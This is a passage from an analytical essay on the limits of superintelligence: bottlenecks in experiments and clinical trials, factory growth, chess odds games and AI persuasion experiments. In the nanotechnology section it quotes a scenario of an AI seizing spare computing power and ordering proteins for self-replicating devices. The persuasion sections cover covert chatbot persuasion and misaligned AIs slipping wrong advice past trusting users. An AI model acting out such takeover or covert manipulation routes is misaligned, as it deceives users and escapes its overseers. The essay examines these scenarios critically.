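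Forecasts matter mainly because they inform decisions, and decisions need conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least as good as top human forecasters on traditional questions but lists conditional ones as an open problem, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened had they won.

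### Control, insurance and redesign

Critics of the argument from chaos reply that a capable agent often does not need to predict. Heninger himself describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then send it up a ramp that earns points and returns it to them. They keep the ball out of the part of the table where nobody can predict its path, so the twelve-bounce limit hardly affects their scores.

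A controller can also correct errors before they grow. An error that doubles every second grows a billionfold in 30 seconds, but if a machine measures and corrects it every tenth of a second, it grows only 7% between corrections. Such fast feedback needs little intelligence, and it helps to hold the turbulent plasma in fusion reactors. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control", and gives the example of a chaotic pendulum that rapid vibration can hold upright.

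That essay also argues that if chaos made plans fail, human plans would fail too, yet people have travelled to the Moon. A sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are, and that nobody can work around the unpredictability that remains. The essay is right that the sceptics haven't shown this, but nobody has shown that a great many useful regularities remain either.

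Controlling a system requires measuring it constantly and having enough force to correct it. Chaotic systems are hard to steer far ahead, even though a tiny push can have a large effect on them. Choosing the right push for next month's weather requires forecasting what each possible push would do, and that forecast has the same horizon as any other. The controller therefore has to steer in short steps and take new measurements after each one. A superintelligence that could only give advice would be less able to do this than one with its own sensors and machines.

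Insurance works without any control over the events it covers. If each of 10,000 houses has a 1% chance of burning down this year, independently of the others, nobody can say which ones will burn, but the number that do will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. An insurer can set its prices accordingly. The method works less well for hurricanes and financial crises, which hit many customers at once.

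People can also redesign whatever an unpredictable event would damage. Engineers cannot predict the date of an earthquake, but they can build houses that survive one. A vaccine that protects against many strains of flu would make forecasting next winter's strain less important. Many of the problems optimists hope a superintelligence will solve are of this type. Curing a disease requires knowledge of how cells behave in general, not a forecast of any one patient's life. Irreducible error is therefore a much stronger objection to claims that an AI will foresee wars than to claims that it will design drugs.

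### Regularities too complex for people

Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that many patterns of cause and effect may remain undiscovered because they are too complicated for a human mind. He calls them "cloud laws" and argues that technology can use them even though they are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Language is his main example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress. Language models now write fluently, although nobody can write down the rules they follow.

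Smith wonders whether economics, politics, plasma and turbulent air might work in the same way. If they do, he argues, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with good tools can come close to AI's scientific ability. People have to simplify a pattern before they can explain it to one another, and a pattern of this kind would be lost if simplified, but a computer can use it without simplifying it. Smith does not claim to know how common such patterns are.

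Weather forecasting gives him some support. AI models do it well without being given the equations of physics, although those equations were already known and helped produce the models' training data. The Fragile Families results are evidence against him, because the most flexible methods predicted only slightly better than four well-chosen facts did.

The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Language models learn from trillions of words, and weather models from decades of observations covering the whole planet. The Fragile Families teams had data on only a few thousand children. Economists studying recessions have only a few dozen well-recorded ones in any large country, and each happened under different laws and technologies. A cloud law of recessions might exist but be impossible to find in such a short record.

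Using such a law to choose a policy would be harder than using it to forecast. A language model only has to learn which words tend to follow others, but a government wants to know what will happen if it does something new, and past records can mislead about that. Cities with more police may have more crime because high crime led them to hire more officers. Analysts can sometimes separate cause from effect with existing data, such as when a lottery or an accident of timing determined who was affected by a policy. Otherwise, somebody has to try the policy to find out what it does.

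## Experiments, materials and time

Trying an idea in the real world takes time, materials and energy, however clever the person or machine that thought of it. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly uses this point to argue against a sudden technological leap. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself. Kelly expects machines to become smarter than people, quite possibly well before 2045, but he thinks "not much" would happen the day after one appeared.

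Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that a machine that had read every paper in biology would still not know how cells age, because nobody has collected the data needed. Collecting them requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would also learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than the cell lives, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, and that takes as long as the processes in those cells.

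Kelly is right that the delay can't be zero, but his argument does not show how long it has to be. He himself hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei attempted an estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body but can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei rejects both the view that such a system would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little. He proposes asking how much more is achieved when intelligence rises a little and all else stays the same, which is the marginal return to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he lists five things that could limit the gains from intelligence in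 the same way.

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner.
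- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic. Others, such as human metabolism, have so many interacting parts that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and fears slow down inventions that work, and Amodei's examples include nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy of a computation.

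Only the last of these is absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around much of the rest, for instance by developing cell tests that replace animal tests, or by helping to reform clinical trials. AI's record so far shows the need for data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

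### How he gets from fifty years to five

Despite these limits, Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. His reasoning has four steps.

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Many are ways to measure or change living things precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR.
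2. Skill limits how often people make them. The same researchers often make several, and many of the projects had little money. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
3. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.
4. AI could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, and most other advances in medicine would follow from them.

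Amodei limits his estimate to tenfold because some experiments have to happen in sequence. If a discovery takes ten experiments in a row and each lasts six months, it takes five years however many laboratories work on it. But a thousand laboratories could make a thousand such discoveries in the same five years, so he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one.

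The argument depends mostly on the second step, and the evidence for that step is weaker than it looks. Hindsight makes CRISPR seem easier to find than it was. Biologists had thousands of other bacterial curiosities to investigate, and nobody could tell which would be useful without testing them. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better equipment and larger teams as well as more skill. Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess informed by his work in the field.

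Others think he is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. No one could be confident of that, but the reader doesn't suggest a way to do it.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

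1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, three of thinking and seven of laboratory work and trials. Thinking ten times as fast would shorten the programme to 7.3 years, making it 1.37 times as fast overall. Instant thinking would shorten it to seven years, or 1.43 times as fast, which saves less than four additional months.

Arvind Narayanan describes a bottleneck of this kind in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that clinical trials are the hard part of developing a treatment, so no amount of progress inside an AI laboratory will cure cancer by itself. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, a central figure in the development of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, suggested at an event in 2026 that some phases of developing a molecule might shrink from four years to one, according to the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. In a ten-year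 programme, that would save three years, as in the example. At the same event, Amodei kept his forecast of ten years of progress in one but acknowledged that it is not happening yet.

Amdahl's law assumes that the other seven years stay the same, but better thinking could change that. Most candidate drugs fail, so choosing better candidates could save entire trials. If a team tests candidates one after another, each attempt takes ten years, and the third one works, then testing that one first would save twenty years.

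| What better thinking achieves | Years until a drug works | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 21 | 1.4 |
| Also, the first candidate works | 7 | 4.3 |
| Also, laboratory work and trials take half as long | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Laboratory work and trials take one year instead | 1 | 30 |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible, but nearly all of it comes from needing fewer and shorter experiments. A company could get part of the same gain by spending more money. If thinking took no time, a company that tested all three candidates at once would also have its drug after seven years, though it would pay for three sets of trials.

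### How much shorter trials could get

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives pass rates for the three phases of clinical trials, using figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 33% of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works. Of those that pass phase 2, 25% to 30% pass phase 3, which tests the drug on up to 3,000 patients. About 6% pass all three, so each success takes roughly 16 candidates.

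If the phases last half a year, a year and a half, and three years, those 16 candidates use about 35 years of trials in total. Doubling the pass rates in phases 2 and 3 would cut the total per successful drug to less than 12 years. The same hospitals and patients could then yield three times as many successful drugs. But each successful drug would still spend five years in trials, so a patient waiting for a particular one would gain only if it would otherwise have failed.

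Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A small effect is hard to distinguish from chance. At the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial needs about 1,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises the recovery rate from 30% to 35%. If the drug raises the rate to 60%, the trial needs only about 40 in each group. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. Amodei points out that they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

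Even a very effective drug needs a large trial to check its safety. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in N, a trial needs about 3N patients, or about 3,000 for a harm that affects one in 1,000. A harm that appears after five years takes five years to observe unless researchers find an earlier warning sign. The vaccine trials were also quick because the virus was spreading fast, so enough volunteers soon caught it. The effects of ageing treatments on lifespan would take much longer to observe. Amodei expects the human lifespan to double, but says that researchers will probably need reliable early measures of ageing to test such treatments quickly. Checking that an early measure predicts a longer life could itself take decades.

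### AI-designed drugs so far

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment from the Japanese company Takeda. *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it did better than a rival drug that works the same way. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. Other candidates have failed, including one in phase 1 and another in the first part of phase 2.

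People also dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Approval would show that a drug partly designed this way can work, but one success cannot show whether AI raises the 6% pass rate.

Evidence from earlier stages is more encouraging. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs attached, compared with a typical 10% to 15%, so laboratories would need about half as many tests for each success. But many drugs attach to their target well and still fail in phase 2 because the target matters less to the disease than researchers had hoped.

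### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up thinking but not experiments, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a survey of 637 British and American scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. Hall also notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented.

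Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its results. Robots could ease the shortage of experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models how scientific output might change if AI did all the non-physical work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that, with the same research budget, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics. It would rise only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Amdahl's law gives a 2.5-fold rise for a 40% share. The model's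 figure is presumably higher because money saved on non-physical work could pay for more laboratory work. With today's AI and widespread adoption, the model gives about a twofold rise in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry.

These results come from a model rather than from measurements, and the model does not fully account for the quality of the hypotheses, which could matter a great deal once ideas outnumber tests. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the main problem then becomes choosing what to test, and that the choice should reflect plausibility, cost and how much uncertainty a result would remove. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, of which five are true, and can test ten a year. If it picks at random, it finds on average one true hypothesis every two years. If AI can rank the hypotheses well enough to put three of the true ones in the first ten,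 the laboratory finds three in the first year with the same equipment. A growing backlog therefore confirms that experiments are the bottleneck, but it also gives a laboratory with good judgement more hypotheses to choose from.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is a popular example of how little brilliant people can do by themselves. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) compares Amodei's "country of geniuses" with Los Alamos, the laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and Richard Feynman worked. He cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculations that Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington state that produced uranium and plutonium. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the project could not have succeeded without its scientists, but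 added that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

A design is useless without the material to build it, and that material can cost 20 times as much as the design. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost.

But Los Alamos contributed more than its 4% share of the cost suggests, because without it there would have been no bomb to use the material the plants made. Scientists and engineers also had to design the plants, so the thinking behind the project cost more than Los Alamos did. Better thinking could have saved money on the plants. The project built several kinds of uranium plant in parallel because nobody knew which method would work best, and a team that knew the answer in advance could have skipped some of them. The project is also evidence that heavy industry doesn't have to be slow. Its leaders chose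 the Tennessee site in September 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945.

Mukunda's other historical example supports the importance of intelligence more than he suggests. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River because the full-sized machine did not behave like his small models. The Wrights, who had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, flew that same year. They could not have done it by thinking alone, but they chose cheap, quick experiments that gave them the information they needed, which made up for having far less money.

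### Learning to drive

In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the one before. In each round, better software lets cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the software. AlphaZero completed the same kind of cycle in a few hours by playing chess against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on drug tests and economic policies, because societies will not allow a rapid increase in experiments on people.

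The AI Futures Project compares the cars with teenage learners and blames poor data efficiency instead. It says that people differ in data efficiency by orders of magnitude, and it expects AI to improve at this as at other things. It treats data efficiency as an input to a forecast rather than a fixed limit. It also points to data that need no new experiments, such as the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day.

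This is a good reply about learning to drive but a weaker one about proving that a car drives safely. American drivers have about one death for every 80 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for rare side effects, a fleet would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more dangerous. More efficient learning wouldn't reduce that distance, though a larger fleet would cover it sooner. 10,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take about six months, but a government would have to let 10,000 unproven cars onto the road. Nonfatal crashes and near misses are more common and so give evidence faster, but they measure the risk of death less directly.

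### Molecular nanotechnology as a shortcut

Some optimists think a superintelligence could avoid slow factories and laboratories by building its own tools from molecules. In one scenario Kelly quotes, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, and a few hours later it works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make proteins, and the packages arrive in two days. Someone mixes the contents, which assemble themselves into a tiny device that follows sound signals and can build more advanced devices.

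Part of this has happened. AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, and laboratories make proteins to order. But no such device has followed, because knowing a protein's shape does not guarantee that it will work with other new proteins. If the device needed 20 new proteins and each design worked 35% of the time, the best rate in Anthropic's test, the chance that all 20 would work at the first attempt would be less than one in a billion. At a success rate of 99%, it would be 82%.

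Parallel testing can make up for some unreliability. If the AI orders ten versions of each of the 20 proteins, and each version has a 35% chance of working, there is about a 76% chance that every protein has at least one working version. But somebody then has to test all 200 versions separately and check that the working ones work together. The scenario's two-day schedule requires designs so reliable that the AI can skip those tests. Evidence from current AI does not show that designs can be that reliable without much more data about how artificial proteins behave.

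Researchers have also long disputed whether more ambitious molecular machines could work. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by guiding molecules into place one at a time. In 1992 he calculated that a mature system could make its own weight in products in about an hour. If it made copies of itself, one gram would become a tonne in 20 hours, given enough energy and raw material.

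Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize, objected in 2001 that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that his designs did not use such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules by bringing the right parts together. Smalley replied that cells do this in water, with a chemistry that cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing might become, and called for experiments.

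Cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, and some bacteria do so in 20 minutes, so Drexler was right that physics permits machines of this general kind. His own designs remain untested. Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that a superintelligence could reshape matter at will with nanobots. Developing nanotechnology would also probably take many experiments, which weakens any plan that depends on it to avoid slow experiments.

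### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Ordinary machines can also build more machines. Today the number of workers limits how useful extra factories are, but robots that could do any physical job would remove that limit. Growth would then depend on how much equipment it takes to produce a given output, and on how much of that output people reinvest. Ignoring other shortages, the growth rate is:

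g = s/k − d

Here k is the value of buildings and equipment needed to produce each dollar of yearly output, s is the share of output that goes into new buildings and equipment, and d is the share of the existing stock that wears out each year. With k at 3, s at 25% and d at 5%, the economy grows about 3% a year, close to the world economy's rate. Lower values of k describe an economy of factories and robots without the houses and roads that make up much of today's capital.

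| k | s | Growth rate | Doubling time | Time for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 3% | 21 years | 210 years |
| 3 | 80% | 22% | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 11 months | 9 years |

The faster cases are similar to a 1980 engineering estimate by a NASA study group, which outlined a 100-ton factory on the Moon that would build a complete copy of itself in a year. Nobody has built anything like it. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, their number doubles every eight years.

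Existing factories could provide a much faster start. The world makes about 90 million cars and other vehicles a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, they weigh as much as 1.9 billion 70-kilogram robots. Converting a tenth of that capacity could in principle yield 190 million robots a year, 40 times the present stock. This estimate is too high, because a robot needs far more precision motors, gears and sensors per kilogram than a car does, and the factories for those parts would have to grow first. But American car makers switched to making tanks and aircraft within months in 1942, so conversion need not take decades.

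A superintelligence could raise growth by designing equipment that is cheaper to build, which lowers k, and by running factories around the clock with less waste. But a new mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to production, and power stations take years to build. Permits and finance take up much of that time, so governments could shorten it. Even growth with a doubling time of one year would be far slower than the fastest software growth in models of an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence that arrived suddenly would have to begin with existing machines, mines and power stations.

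## Outdoing other people: contests and persuasion

Slow trials and scarce factories hold back everyone, so they matter less when the aim is to outdo a rival who faces the same delays. The value of intelligence is partly absolute and partly relative. A vaccine has absolute value because it protects people whoever invents it. Relative value depends on being better than rivals, and a small lead can be enough, as when a racehorse wins the whole prize by running only slightly faster than the next horse. The third and fourth premises of the optimistic argument, about finding solutions and carrying them out, concern absolute value, so a machine could fall short on both and still make its owner very rich or powerful.

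The value of outdoing rivals shrinks when they catch up. If both campaigns in an election become twice as persuasive, the result may not change. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026 would be most useful to a spy agency while no other agency knew about them. A forecaster who is slightly better than the market profits only until others copy the method.

### How small advantages add up

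Gwern uses contests to answer the claim that slightly better problem-solving brings only slightly better results. He points out that athletes win races by fractions of a second and that an extra 1% return a year is worth a fortune to a large investor. Someone who invests $1 billion at 6% a year instead of 5% has $1.4 billion more after 30 years.

Repetition makes an advantage more reliable. Going by their ratings, Gwern calculates that the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but would have won 99.8% of five-game matches. (The second figure ignores draws, which are common between strong players.)

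Much smaller advantages are enough if the contest is long. Suppose one side has a 52% chance of winning each of 441 rounds. It wins 229 on average and needs 221 for a majority. The standard deviation of its wins is √(441 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 10.5, so its average is 0.84 standard deviations above an even split, and it has about an 80% chance of winning most of the rounds.

| Rounds | 51% per round | 52% per round | 55% per round |
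|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 66% | 84% |
| 441 | 66% | 80% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 90% | 99.9% |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of rounds needed to reach the same chance of winning overall. The calculation also assumes that every round counts equally, the chance of winning each round never changes, one result does not affect the next, and nobody has to drop out. Real rivals learn from defeat, which pushes a 52% chance back towards 50%. In a war or a takeover battle, a single round may decide the outcome.

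### Skill against resources

A different calculation covers contests in which a side can run out of resources. The loser of each round pays the winner one unit, and the contest ends when one side has nothing left. If the more skilful side wins 52% of rounds and starts with i of the N units in play, its chance of winning them all is (1 − r<sup>i</sup>)/(1 − r<sup>N</sup>), where r is 0.48/0.52. In the table, the more skilful side starts with a tenth of its opponent's resources.

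| Units at the start | Chance with equal skill | Chance with a 52% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 10 | 9% | 13% |
| 10 against 100 | 9% | 55% |
| 30 against 300 | 9% | 91% |

Skill can therefore overcome a tenfold disadvantage, but only if each round risks a small part of what the poorer side owns. The richer side does better by forcing a few large rounds.

Resources usually affect the chance of winning each round as well. In Frederick Lanchester's 1916 model of battle, where every soldier can fire at any enemy, an army's strength is the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number. An army outnumbered three to one needs soldiers nine times as effective to draw.

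### Chess without a piece

Chess offers data on this trade-off because a strong program can start a game with a piece missing. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, that play such "odds" games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a test at slow time limits, with prize money for the human players. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers fast games in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players.

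| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 22–9 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Lower-rated players, mostly juniors | 2.5–2.5 |
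| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Felix Xie, international master | 32–25 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the last of these challenges, which attracted several grandmasters and nine international masters. An extra rook or queen would normally decide a game between strong players at once.

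More time helps people a lot. Leela's results at rook odds correspond to a rating of about 2900 in fast games, higher than almost any human's, but only 2321 in slow ones. The gap is closer to 500 points if we count only its slow games against titled players, and by the rating formula a player 500 points stronger scores about 95%. Kaufman estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would break even against Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would do so at knight odds. The knight estimate is less certain because the Jerusalem event included only two such games. In the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman suggests that even ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make knight odds about fair for Nakamura, though another member doubts that the extra time could help that much.

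Leela starts these games in positions that a perfect opponent would always win, so it depends on its opponent's mistakes. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, says that in odds games the best moves matter less than keeping the tension, even if that means sacrificing more pawns. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Superior skill can make up for missing resources when the opponent is under pressure and has many chances to make mistakes. It is worth much less against a careful opponent with a simple winning plan and plenty of time.

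Chess may exaggerate how much skill is worth. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can easily practise millions of games. Leela's opponents also cannot call for reinforcements, consult another program or switch Leela off, as a government might.

Chess may also understate how much intelligence helps. A comment on the LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that chess offers more choices than tic-tac-toe, where extra intelligence soon stops helping, and that the physical world offers far more than chess. In the physical world, an agent can act in secret, find allies, make several moves while its opponent makes one, or pick a different contest. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more, so we can't convert a chess handicap into a number of soldiers or dollars.

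### Persuading people in conversation

Finding allies requires persuasion, and researchers have directly compared AI with skilled people at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured each change against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

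| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the proposals, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual persuader did reliably better than the AI. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

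The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its persuasive effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This somewhat supports the view that people are already near the limit of what a short message can do, but someone using AI to persuade people in practice has no reason to slow it down.

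In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got a new chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. Participants were also paid to read and reply, unlike most voters.

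### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views while they use it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

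Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, though the margin of error for the 1-point estimate includes zero.

The open conversations showed that the models could argue well enough, but they rarely had a chance to. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Lack of exposure does not explain the whole difference, since the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the argument because of their assigned version. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation. In conversations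 that raised the subject, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Participants who used the covert version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. A company could have its chatbot argue more forcefully, or train a model specifically for persuasion, but more forceful arguments would be easier to detect.

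The two experiments are consistent with each other. AI is very persuasive once someone has agreed to discuss the subject, but getting that attention is a separate problem, and intelligence may not solve it. Short, open messages can also persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in surveys of 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But such advertisements have small effects, and Velez and colleagues describe the covert effect they found as comparable.

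### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that there is no reason to put the limit at the best persuader seen so far, because someone who had only seen one village could not have predicted a Ronald Reagan or a Steve Jobs.

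Neither experiment tests the prediction. Velez and colleagues measured opinions rather than actions, and they did not compare the chatbot with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with trained people, but changing someone's mind about a policy need not harm anyone. Their donation experiment comes closest because donors gave up real money, but most people who give 20 pence to a children's charity probably think it well spent. A direct test would compare AI with a skilled fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings, but researchers could not ethically do this for real.

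The results do count against the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. They are weaker evidence about cases where the listener has a strong reason to refuse, but the listener may have no such reason. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which trusting the AI is nearly always in people's interest, and the danger is that they will not notice the rare piece of advice that is wrong. It argues that people are wrong to imagine a salesman pushing a bad deal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of such claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

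### Whether intelligence brings power

More generally, sceptics doubt that a superintelligence would win contests because wealth, law, armies and allies decide most conflicts, and a clever adviser does not automatically control any of them. A court can freeze a bank account however intelligent its owner is. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. The cleverest people are not usually in charge either. In Swedish military tests, the typical head of a large company scored only about one standard deviation above the average man, a level that about one man in six reaches.

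Optimists, and many who fear AI, answer that people acquired wealth, laws and armies, which no other animal has, by being intelligent. Gwern notes that humans have 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat, and that each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before. Together they still produced a species that controls the planet. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, that differences between people show little about a mind far outside the human range, also applies to the company heads.

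This reply shows that intelligence can lead to power, but not that it does so quickly or alone. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people but far less power. Humans had brains like ours long before they had banks or standing armies, which depended on knowledge accumulated over a long time. An AI would start with most of that knowledge in written form, but without the property or legal rights people have built up.

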